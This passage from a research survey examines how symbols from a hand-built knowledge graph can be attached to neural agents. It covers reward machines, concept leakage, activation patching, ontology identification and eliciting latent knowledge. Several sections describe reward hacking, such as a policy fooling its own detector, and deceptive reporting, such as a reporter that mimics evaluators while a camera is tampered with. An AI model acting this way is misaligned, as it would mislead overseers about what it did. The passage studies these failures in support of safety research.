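Training on many tasks at once should remove most of these mistakes, and a follow-up study supports this. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on many different instructions over the same symbols. The agent received 1 for completing an instruction, −1 for making it impossible to complete, and 0 otherwise. This kind of sparse reward had been too uninformative in a single task, but with many tasks it was enough for the network to learn the symbols, in both a grid world and a continuous navigation environment.

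The agents also followed instructions they had not seen in training, almost as well as agents with the true labelling function. This is better evidence of correct grounding than reward on a training task, because an agent that had swapped the gem and the pickaxe would fail whenever an instruction mentioned only one of them. The method assumes that exactly one symbol applies at each step. This suits an agent that stands on one object at a time, but a street can contain a pedestrian and a red light together. Pannacci and colleagues point out that each combination can be treated as its own symbol, though this greatly increases the number of symbols to learn.

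Designers can also build the environment's structure into the network. The agent in *SymDQN* (2025) collects shapes worth different rewards and learns to recognise them with the help of logical axioms. Marconato and colleagues explain that shortcuts do not appear there because the design divides the picture into 25 patches, one for each cell, and gives the agent extra knowledge of how the environment works. Designers would have to find new restrictions for a different environment.

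*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) instead learns the automaton as well as the symbols. The agent needs no description of the task, and it generally received more reward during training than recurrent networks did. Dewidar and Umili call the result far more explainable, since an automaton is small enough to read. But the automaton's symbols are numbered outputs of a network, and someone still has to work out what each number stands for. The method therefore doesn't help an operator who already has a hand-built graph attach it to the agent.

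### Hints from a language model

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) combines reward with hints. Its agents play three Atari games using rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". The agent has to learn what "left of" means in each game, but not how to recognise a ladder, because a program reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. Each relation is a small network that takes the offset between two objects, as a fraction of the screen's width and height, and returns the degree to which the relation holds.

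For every relation, a language model writes a short program that expresses its usual meaning. Training compares the program's output with the network's on a 49-by-49 grid of offsets and adds the average disagreement *D* to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

*L* = *L*(reward) + *c* · (1 − *γt*/*T*) · *D*

Here *t* is the current training step out of *T*, *c* is the strength of the hint, and *γ* controls how much the hint fades. With *γ* = 1, it has no influence by the end. The table gives average scores in simplified versions of two games, without enemies:

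| Source of the relations' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Functions written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Claude's programs, used as they are | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward, with Claude's programs as hints | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither reward nor the language model was enough by itself. In Seaquest, reward alone did nearly as well as the experts, so the hint added little.

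Shindo and colleagues worry that an agent trained on reward alone could swap "left" and "right". The rule about ladders gives some protection. The action "go right" already moves the player right, so an agent that swapped the two relations would walk away from the ladder and lose reward. Reward does much less to fix the exact boundary of a relation. Training favours treating "left of the ladder" as true wherever going right increases reward, which may not be everywhere to the left of the ladder.

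In Skiing, the skier must steer before reaching a flag, so the learned relation "left of the flag" came to cover a diagonal area ahead of each flag. Shindo and colleagues present this as a successful adaptation, and it does work for playing the game, but somebody reading the rule would take "left" in its ordinary sense. The evidence about grounding consists of heatmaps that the researchers judged by eye. They did not measure how accurately the learned relations matched their intended meanings.

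The full games, with enemies, also show how poorly reward can reflect what a designer wants. In Kangaroo, the agent with Claude's hints had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the goal only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for an agent with the experts' functions. In Seaquest, the agent with the experts' functions had the highest score but completed no rescues, while the agent with hints from GPT-4o completed 1.05 per game.

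### Labelling before acting

A few labelled examples of each would make the gem and the pickaxe easy to tell apart. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) record trajectories before reinforcement learning begins, label every step with the symbols that apply, and train a detector on the labelled steps. An operator can then describe any new task as a reward machine. The agent runs the detector on its observations to compute its own reward, and learns the task without outside feedback.

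Li and colleagues used two environments: a grid of coloured shapes, which the agent sees as an image, and a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes. Because the agent computes its own reward, a high reward would not show that the grounding had worked. They therefore scored the final behaviour with the true labels, which the agent could not access while learning. On three of the grid tasks, the average score was between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1. The robot scored 1,538 for holding up a red box, compared with 736 for the best recorded trajectory. It also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recording involved more than one box. On the task of finding and lifting a green box, it averaged only 0.61 out of 1.

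This is the best test of grounding among these learning agents, though a score for a whole task doesn't show which symbol caused a failure. The labels came from a function the researchers wrote by hand for the simulator. With a real robot, people would have to label the recordings, at the costs described for concept supervision.

### The policy chooses the evidence

The counts for the reward-machine tasks assume that the agent tries every possible path. A real agent tries mainly the paths that its policy favours. Consider the task "visit the pickaxe, then the gem, and the door at any time". All the assignments that fit it get these three objects right, provided that the agent explores fully. The next table shows the number of steps left after each object, for three routes that all complete the task:

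| Route | Correct names | `pickaxe` and `door` swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe, door, gem | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Door, pickaxe, gem | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Pickaxe, gem, door | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |

Only the third route reveals the swap, because a gem has no effect on the automaton if it comes before the pickaxe. If the first route is shorter, a good policy will settle on it and stop producing the evidence needed to correct the names. The operator would then have to make the agent take routes it has learned to avoid, or give it tasks that require them, whereas an operator with a fixed set of images could add the missing kind.

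Umili and colleagues note that exploration and symbol learning depend on each other. Exploration supplies the data for learning the symbols, and the agent uses the symbols to track its progress, which shapes where it goes next. Mistakes are often the most informative part of this data. Dewidar and Umili found that their method had its largest advantage in tasks with something to avoid, which they attribute to the immediate penalty for touching it. As the agent learns to stay away, those penalties become rare. Similarly, a car that drives well will collect almost no evidence of what happens when it fails to stop for a pedestrian.

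The robot experiment is more direct evidence that an agent's behaviour limits what it can learn about its symbols. A robot that moves at random almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box, so Li and colleagues had to control it by hand to record examples of either. But the trained policy could then reach situations unlike any in the recordings. The detector handled three boxes in one episode, but it isn't guaranteed to handle every situation a policy reaches.

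### When a wrong symbol pays

When an agent computes its own reward from a detector, training can teach it to exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector for "the red box is off the table" is 99.9% accurate on recorded frames, and its errors occur when the arm hides whether there is a gap under the box. A policy that learns to hold the arm in that position can collect the full reward without lifting the box, and the detector will then be wrong in nearly every frame.

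Li and colleagues saw this pattern in a comparison system that predicted the reward for each whole task from the same recordings, instead of detecting separate symbols. In the robot environment, its policy earned a high return according to the system's own predictions but almost nothing according to the true labels. This is good evidence of the danger in learned rewards but weaker evidence of the danger in learned predicates, because the version with separate detectors did well on the same tasks. That result suggests that small, reusable concepts are harder to exploit than a single prediction of a rare success. Li and colleagues still list the problem as a risk, because ambiguity in a symbol's meaning carries over to every task that uses it.

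In the Atari agents, reward can change the predicate. In Kangaroo, Shindo and colleagues found that "on the ladder" had become biased towards the top platform, even for ladders on lower floors. They think the large reward for reaching the top probably caused this. "Left of the ladder" also sometimes activated for a ladder on a different floor. Such errors typically appeared when the hint from the language model was too weak. The evidence is a handful of heatmaps, and they didn't vary the reward at the top to test their explanation.

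Neural Reward Machines largely avoid this incentive. The environment supplies the reward, and the network that identifies objects only learns to predict it, so the agent gains nothing by making the network identify a gem that isn't there. But this requires an environment that can already detect when the agent has succeeded, and Ground-Compose-Reinforce is for operators who don't have one.

### Links that go out of date

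An operator might instead use a probe to attach the graph to the agent's representation, then let the agent keep learning. Suppose the policy computes its preferences among actions as *Wz*, where *z* is the representation and *W* is a weight matrix. Further training could change the representation to *Az*, for some invertible matrix *A*, and the weights to *WA*⁻¹. Since (*WA*⁻¹)(*Az*) = *Wz*, the agent would act as before and earn the same reward.

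A probe with fixed weights *w* would now compute *w* · *Az* instead of *w* · *z*. If *A* swapped the coordinates for people and red lights, the old `pedestrian` probe would detect red lights. Real training is unlikely to produce such a neat swap, but reward does not keep the representation fixed. A link that the operator had carefully verified could therefore become wrong without any change in the agent's behaviour.

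GRAIL provides some evidence that learned concepts do change during training. As the hint fades, the relations drift away from the language model's programs, and the agent reaches more goals in Kangaroo. This drift helps at first because the programs were too crude for the game. To stop it from going too far, Shindo and colleagues froze the relations before training the rest of the agent on the full game. They explain that short-term rewards could otherwise distort the relations, but freezing also prevents the relations from adapting. They also report that "close to an enemy" broadened in Seaquest to suit the way enemies move, which is hard to reconcile with freezing every relation after a first stage that had no enemies.

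This evidence concerns small networks that only compute a named relation, so it doesn't show how quickly a probe on a policy's internal representation becomes inaccurate. An operator can check the probe's accuracy by testing it on the same set of labelled scenes after each round of training. This takes little effort, but it detects only the changes that show up in those scenes.

Neural Reward Machines and Ground-Compose-Reinforce use a separate network for the symbols, so changes in the policy don't affect that network. This makes the link more stable, but it connects the graph to the agent's surroundings, not to the policy's own representation of them.

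### Language models that consult a graph

The distinction matters even more for a language model, which can read the graph's terms directly. OntoAct gives the model the schema, the rules and the current readings as text, and passes the model's proposals to the verifier in symbolic form. The verifier can reject a proposal that uses the wrong type of machine or contradicts a reading, but it has no access to the activations that led the model to write the proposal.

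Lee and colleagues could therefore replace the model without attaching the ontology to anything new. On medium-sized factories, their agent repaired 83.3% of faults with GPT-5.6 Luna and all of them with GPT-5.6 Terra. The verifier would treat identical proposals from the two models the same way, even though the models may represent a supply failure quite differently inside. This is convenient for an engineer, but it also means the ontology gives no more insight into one model's internal state than into the other's.

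The model connects a term like `supplier` to what it learned about the word in training and to what the prompt says about it. The factory test reduces the help from training by using plant-specific identifiers instead of Factorio's vocabulary, which resembles McDermott's proposal to rename a program's symbols and see what still works. The agent's success suggests that it can use the relations described in the records without relying on familiar machine names. But this shows only that the model handles the text competently, and it doesn't identify which activations correspond to a term.

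To attach the graph to those activations, an operator would need a probe or a similar tool. They could give the model reports from factories with and without a supply failure, record its activations, and train a probe to separate the two groups. If the reports of failures also tend to contain the word "empty", the probe may detect the word. Even with balanced wording, the probe may detect that a report describes a failure, rather than that the model has concluded there is one. The operator would need cases where the two differ, such as a report that mentions a failure but gives good reasons to disbelieve it.

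## Whether the agent's behaviour depends on the attached symbols

Even if a probe correctly reads `pedestrian` from a car's representation in every scene the operator tries, the car's policy network may not use that information. If the network brakes only when the traffic ahead brakes, the car will usually stop for people in town. When a pedestrian is on a road with no other traffic, the probe will still output `pedestrian`, but the car will not brake.

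Three claims about a symbol are easy to confuse. A symbol is readable if a classifier can recover it from the representation. It is correct if it comes on exactly when the intended concept applies. It drives the action if changing only the state behind it would change what the car does. The symbols recovered by the probe above are readable and correct but do not drive the action, and probe accuracy is evidence only for the first two claims. In the miswired junction car, the symbols determine every decision but are all wrong.

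### Leakage

Concept bottleneck models are meant to guarantee the third claim, because they compute their answer from the named concepts alone. But the concepts are usually scores between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

Suppose a car has one concept, `pedestrian`, but good drivers stop for cyclists too. Training might produce these scores:

| Scene | Share of scenes | Score for `pedestrian` | Symbol, with a cutoff of 0.5 | Action |
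|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 0.1 | off | go |
| Cyclist crossing | 25% | 0.4 | off | stop |
| Pedestrian crossing | 25% | 0.9 | on | stop |

The last part of the model has learned to stop the car whenever the score is above 0.25. The symbol and the action are both right in every scene. Yet the car stops for cyclists while its only symbol is off, because the score also carries information about cyclists, which is called leakage. Training that minimises a weighted sum of the concept and answer errors encourages leakage, since raising the cyclist's score from 0.1 to 0.4 adds a little to the concept error and greatly reduces the answer error.

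Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a concepts-task leakage score. For a concept with true value *c* and predicted score *ĉ*, and an answer *y*, it is:

CTL = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. The predicted score determines the action, so its mutual information with the action is 1 bit, whereas that of the true value of `pedestrian` is only 0.31 bits. The leakage score is therefore 0.69. A second score, ICL, measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about each other than the true ones do.

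Another test sets every concept to its true value and checks the answers. For cyclists, the score would change from 0.4 to 0 and the car would drive on, so its accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. Parisini and colleagues compare the accuracy after such a change with that of a final stage trained on the true concepts. That stage would also reach only 75% here, so the difference would be zero despite the leak. They accept that this test can prove leakage but can't rule it out.

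Ordinary accuracy is even less informative. Parisini and colleagues trained two models to perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, using images of simple 3D shapes. With the true concepts filled in, one model matched the reference and the other scored 67 percentage points below it. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

Debole and colleagues used a related measure to test their celebrity models for hidden information. They trained one classifier to predict the answer from the model's concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. They counted any advantage for the first classifier as leakage. Such estimates depend on the tools used, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of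 classifier affected how stable their own measure was.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 closes the channel, as long as the concepts are also trained separately from the answer. In the example, this would lower accuracy by 25 points. Fixed rules narrow the channel but don't close it. If DeepProbLog gives `pedestrian` and `red_light` a probability of 0.3 each, the probability of `stop` is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The system answers `stop`, although anyone reading the two symbols would think both were off.

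*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on the grounds that a list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some way to use the rest of the input. It proposes penalising wrong answers after all the concepts have been set to their true values, which teaches the model to respond to corrections. In a bird identification task with 22 concepts, a model that also had 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. Both recognised the concepts about equally well. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five activations that mattered most for each species, about as many as two non-leaking models trained from different starting points did.

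That is a good argument for someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them, but it is less help to an operator who wants the graph to explain the agent's action. The 26-point gap suggests that the model identified about a quarter of the birds correctly only because of unnamed information.

### A second path to the action

Those 500 activations are a side channel, which carries information from the input to the answer without passing through the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model relies on a side channel with the Sidechannel Independence Score. The score is the share of inputs for which the model's answer stays the same when the side channel's output is replaced with something that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data.

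Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, where the digits alone determine the answer and the model was flexible enough to add them. Designers who include a side channel as a backup therefore can't assume that the model will use it only when the concepts are insufficient. Penalising differences between the two runs greatly reduced reliance on the side channel. In a model that judged whether celebrities looked young, the penalty shifted most of the weight to named features such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

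Leakage scores can miss a side channel. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 benchmark, reports a CTL leakage score of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. The paper explains that ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing leaks through them.

Correcting a symbol can be misleading for a similar reason. In the design described in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), changing a concept leaves the side channel at its old value. The answer may respond to the change and still depend heavily on the side channel. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel carries much of the information about the task.

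*BlendRL* (2024) combines a logic policy, which follows rules about objects, with a neural policy, which reacts to the screen. In Atari games, the logic policy kept producing clear explanations while the neural policy was choosing the actions, but these explanations could leave out the object that mattered, such as a monkey right next to the player. They would seem sensible to a reader even though the rules had not determined the agent's action.

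Rules can also guide an agent's exploration during training. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rules such as "pick up a key if it is the same colour as the door" steer the agent towards promising actions. The rules affect the experience from which a neural network learns the value of each action, but the trained network may not represent or follow them.

An operator could adapt Debot and Marra's score to a car with both paths. The operator would replay recorded scenes with the direct path held at its average and count how often the action changes. If it changes in 30% of scenes, the graph alone cannot account for the car's behaviour in those scenes.

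### Changing a symbol

The most direct test of the third claim is to change a symbol and check whether the action follows the graph. This test is nearly useless if the inference layer alone controls the car, because setting `pedestrian` to true makes the layer derive `stop` whatever the symbol is attached to. Even the miswired car would pass. The test is informative when a learned network chooses the action, but then the operator has to change the network's activations.

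In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, did this with their train classifiers and ontology:

1. Collect 200 images that show a concept and 200 that don't.
2. For every neuron, measure how little its activations in the two groups overlap.
3. Select the neurons that separate the groups best.
4. Record each selected neuron's median activation with the concept present and with it absent.
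5. Run a new image through the network, overwrite the selected neurons with one set of medians, and compare the output with what the ontology implies.

For example, a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, and all war trains are of type A. If an image shows only the passenger car, switching on "reinforced car" should change the output to type A. The researchers also tested cases in which the output should stay the same. For four concepts, the output was as expected in 91% to 100% of cases, and they had to change only 11 to 21 of about two million neurons.

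They then used mapping networks, their probes for ontology concepts, to test whether changing one concept affected another. Switching on "empty train" made "passenger car" disappear in 95.6% of trains that had one, but switching on "passenger car" made "empty train" disappear in only 2% of empty trains. "Empty trains have no passenger cars" and "trains with passenger cars are not empty" are logically equivalent, but the network behaved as though it had learned only the first. Alternatively, the network may detect empty trains along a path that the altered neurons don't feed. In either case, an operator could not rely on the network to draw the inferences that follow from the ontology.

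The method also worked on real images. For two features of road signs, the outputs matched expectations in 91% to 100% of cases. In another test, a classifier's accuracy on Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, fell from 70% to 36% when their faces were covered, then rose to 64% when the researchers switched on "Rhodesian ridgeback face". But every example of the face came from a dog of that breed, so the researchers may have switched on the breed itself.

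Step 3 has a more general weakness. To decide how many neurons to select, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked which number best produced the expected outputs on a validation set. They therefore chose the neurons partly for having the effect that the test measures. The results on new images show that these neurons can control the output in the intended way, but are weaker evidence that the network normally relies on them.

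### Exchanging states and removing a concept

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies a value from another input instead of using a typical one. For the junction, the operator would:

1. Run the network on scene A, where a person is crossing on green, and store its activations.
2. Run it on scene B, an empty road with a green light.
3. During the second run, replace the part of the state thought to carry `pedestrian` with its value from scene A.
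4. Check whether the car now stops, as the graph requires.

If that part is a single direction with unit vector *v*, the new state is *z*_B + (*v* · *z*_A − *v* · *z*_B)*v*. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these exchanges, over many pairs of scenes, after which the agent's action matches the action derived from the graph.

This test can expose the miswired car. The car's `pedestrian` state responds to red lights, and the light is green in both scenes, so the exchange changes nothing and the car drives on. The test works because the operator knows what the scenes show, which is evidence from outside the graph.

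Removing a concept from the representation tests whether the behaviour survives without it. For a linear probe with weights *w*, subtracting (*w* · *z* / ‖*w*‖²)*w* from *z* makes the probe give the same output for every scene. Another probe may still find the concept in what remains, so the operator repeats the step with new probes until they do no better than guessing. If the car then stops for people as often as before, its braking probably depended on something else. Any damage to the representation might affect driving, so the operator also removes random directions for comparison.

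A negative result is not conclusive either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that language models can have backup components that become active when another component is disabled. Similarly, the car might normally use its `pedestrian` state but switch to a substitute when that state is disabled.

### Effects the network does not normally produce

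A successful exchange can also mislead, because Makelov and colleagues showed that it can work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Suppose one layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a person is crossing and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is always 0, though the car would brake if it rose above 0.4. So the layer plays no part in the car's braking.

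The state is (1, 0) in scene A and (0, 0) in scene B. If we exchange the direction halfway between the two coordinates, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the formula gives a new state of (0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate is above 0.4, so the car brakes. This direction looks like the car's concept of a pedestrian because it correlates with people and controls the brakes, but the correlation and the control come from different coordinates.

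They found a real case in a language model that had to name the person receiving something in a sentence. A learned direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. A direction elsewhere in the model did hold up under further experiments, so they did not reject the method.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

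Whichever side is right, it helps to compare the effect of exchanging one direction with the effect of copying the whole state. In the two-coordinate example, copying the whole state from scene A gives (1, 0) and the car doesn't brake, so exchanging the one direction has an effect that copying the whole state lacks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose the whole state as the standard reference because copying it involves no learning. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Here the exchanged direction raises the second coordinate by 0.5 and the remaining direction lowers it by 0.5, for a total of zero.

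Learned directions often change a network's output more than replacing the entire input does. When a small language model judged film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to training that keeps rewarding larger effects, and most of it disappeared when they trained directions to match the network's own effect instead. A larger response therefore doesn't show that the operator has found a purer version of the concept.

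The search for a concept's location can also be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some map can align any network with any algorithm if the map can be as complex as needed. In their experiments, complex maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to that only after a model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples, so testing on new data is not enough to rule out an overly flexible map.

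Even a perfect score may not rule out other accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found competing algorithms for a single small network that each had an interchange accuracy of 100%.

### Which evidence would be persuasive

An operator would have a strong case that `pedestrian` drives the car's braking if several tests with different weaknesses agreed. The operator should fix a simple map, preferably linear, between the symbol and the network's state before testing it on new scenes. Swapping the mapped state between scenes should change the action exactly when the graph implies a change. The effect should be no larger than that of copying the whole state, and the same search for a map should fail on an untrained copy of the network. Removing the concept should make the car miss pedestrians without making it drive worse in general. If there is a direct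 neural path, holding it constant should rarely change the action.

These tests could give the same results if a symbol were attached to the wrong concept. If everyone in the operator's scenes is on a zebra crossing, each exchange copies "a person on a zebra crossing" along with "a person", so the tests can't distinguish the two concepts any better than a probe's accuracy can.

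## Whether this is the same problem as translating an agent's world model

AI alignment researchers ran into a very similar difficulty without using knowledge graphs. They wanted to give an agent a goal about the outside world, but the agent would have learned its own model of that world, in terms nobody else could read. They call the task of finding the goal's objects in such a model the ontology identification problem. If attaching a graph requires solving this problem, the operator who writes the graph still has the hardest part of the work to do.

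### The diamond maximiser

The standard example, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program has unlimited computing power, so the difficulty is mostly in stating the goal. Diamond looks easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Even if the agent has learned to predict its camera's images very well, its programmers still can't tell which part of its model, if any, stands for carbon. They could ask for pictures of diamonds instead, but then the agent could take over the camera and show itself pictures. They may also not know what carbon ultimately consists of, in which case they couldn't write a final definition even if they could read the model.

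Fixing the agent's vocabulary in advance, much as a hand-built graph does, seems to avoid these problems, but it can fail when the agent observes something the vocabulary cannot express. In an example from Arbital, programmers in about 1900 know about atoms but not about nuclei. They allow the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and they mark each carbon atom with the number 6. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the 6s that have four 6s as neighbours. When the agent later observes nuclear and quantum effects, it cannot conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because all its hypotheses assume that atoms are indivisible. The simplest hypothesis left is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined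 universe outside that computer and gives no value to the carbon in ours.

The junction graph had a small version of this trouble with cyclists, for whom it had no symbol.

A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known general formula for it. One difficulty is that new detail creates new borderline cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and physics doesn't determine whether it should count towards the goal. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the question is how much we should care about it. An operator would face the same kind of decision when classifying someone pushing a bicycle.

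One of Arbital's suggestions is to find carbon by its description. A program would search the agent's model for things made of six Xs near six Ys and six Zs, which share Xs with four similar things. The description works like a small set of axioms, and the programmers could repeat the search whenever the model changed. The search would still find carbon if it swapped protons and neutrons. But taken literally, the description leaves out carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1% of natural carbon, so the programmers could exclude it without having considered it.

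A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the puzzle is mostly an artefact of the example. The commenter argued that writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamond in it is an obvious dead end, and that a system that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could learn it again under new physics. This is a fair criticism of the diamond as a picture of alignment in general, but it is much less reassuring about hand-built graphs, because their builders do write a model of the world and then point to things in it.

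### Translating the model or predicting the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from an agent that learns its own concepts. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls it closely related to ontology identification.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the camera's images and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so the video looks fine. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore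 add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

They describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault for a diamond.
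- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video.

Let *s* be the state of the world according to the predictor, and *v* the video it expects. The translator answers from *c*(*s*), where *c* maps the predictor's terms to human ones. The simulator answers from *H*(*v*), the conclusion a person would draw from the video (leaving the plan aside). When the camera shows what is in the room, the two agree. When it shows a diamond that is no longer there, *c*(*s*) gives "no" to the question of whether the diamond is in the room, and *H*(*v*) gives "yes". Since people label only situations they understand, both reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel a few of these situations, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

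Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training that rewards an agent for giving the answers an evaluator believes. Suppose first that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator.

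The main theorem rules out certainty that the agent will be honest, but an honest agent could still be the likely result. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that look inside the agent. Its most relevant assumption here is that the agent and its developers share one list of uniquely named variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues assume this to set mismatched ontologies aside. A well-made graph is supposed to provide roughly the same thing, but the simulator is still possible even under this assumption.

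### What the annotator would label

A grounding map for `pedestrian` can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a van has stopped in the next lane and a person is crossing in front of it, hidden from the car's camera. The car tracked the person for several seconds before they disappeared, and its laser scanner still picks up movement under the van. The annotators see only one camera frame at a time, so they label this one as having no pedestrian.

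One candidate map reports the car's own estimate of whether somebody is crossing, and another predicts what an annotator would mark. On 1,000 labelled frames, 20 of them like this one, a perfect version of the first map disagrees with 20 labels and a perfect version of the second disagrees with none. If the operator discards those 20 frames, both match every remaining label. Even a perfect version of the first map can't match these annotators' labels better than a perfect version of the second, because the second predicts those labels by definition.

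The graph's axioms don't distinguish the two maps either. An annotator who sees a green light and nobody crossing believes the car should go. The map that predicts the annotator activates `green_light`, the inference layer derives `go`, and all four axioms hold. A larger graph wouldn't help as long as the annotators believed its contents, as they presumably would if people like them had written it.

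Evidence from other sources can distinguish between the maps. The operator can have someone cross in front of a van on a test track and label the frames according to what was staged, or label them using later frames in which the person steps out. Christiano and colleagues consider the same remedy for the vault, where one person tries to fool the others and then supplies the labels. But they note that a reporter could simulate a better-informed human who checks for every trick a human could invent. That reporter would fail only when the tampering relied on something no human understood.

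This is a serious reply in the vault case, because the imagined AI knows physics that its owners don't. It has little force at the junction, where people can stage or check almost everything that matters about pedestrians. The annotator problem is real there, and an operator who ignored it could cause a crash, but the solution is to collect better labels.

### The argument from the graph to the old problem

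The case for saying that a hand-built graph leads back to ontology identification has four premises:

1. The graph's symbols bear on the agent only through the grounding map.
2. The evidence for the map consists of the axioms and a finite number of labels and answers.
3. Several maps fit this evidence.
4. Some of the maps that fit disagree in cases that matter.

If all four premises are true, an operator with a graph still has to choose among candidate features on evidence that doesn't settle the choice. Some of the premises are better supported than others, and some are true only in a weaker form than the argument seems to require.

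One objection to the first premise is that the agent could be built to plan in the graph's own symbols, which would leave no second model to translate. *Research Agenda* aims at something like this, a powerful and easily interpretable world model that its builders construct directly, outside any agent. Such a model would be a great improvement on unlabelled activations. But something must still turn camera images into its symbols, so it would need a grounding map between the sensors and the symbols, and a fixed vocabulary brings back the trouble with physics in 1900. A language model that reads the graph as text also needs grounding, since it relies on links between words and things that it learned in training. The premise holds if "grounding map" covers every such link, whoever or whatever made it.

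The second premise is false as it stands, because operators can also look inside the network and prefer some maps to others. Christiano and colleagues try several preferences of this kind and look for a case that defeats each one:

- *Prefer simple reporters.* A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which ought to make it complicated. But the translator grows more complicated as the predictor's model does, and past some size the simulator is the simpler of the two.
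- *Prefer fast reporters.* The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful, though it fails if the training questions are easy to answer by human reasoning.
- *Penalise reliance on late results.* The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. But a reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it was clear that a thief would leave no trace, before the theft was even certain.

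An entry in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that produce identical videos, though the diamond is missing from one. A simulator gives the same answer in both, so the entry proposes rewarding reporters whose answers differ. A bad reporter might still pass by changing something irrelevant in its answers whenever the hidden facts differed. The test seems more useful for a car, where an operator could pair identical camera frames with different laser readings and check whether `pedestrian` changed as it should.

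These counterexamples show only that a preference can fail for some possible predictor. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they want a method that works however the AI thinks. An operator with one particular car needs only a method that works for that car. The second premise should therefore also include in the evidence tests of the network's internals and assumptions about which maps are natural, none of which comes with a guarantee.

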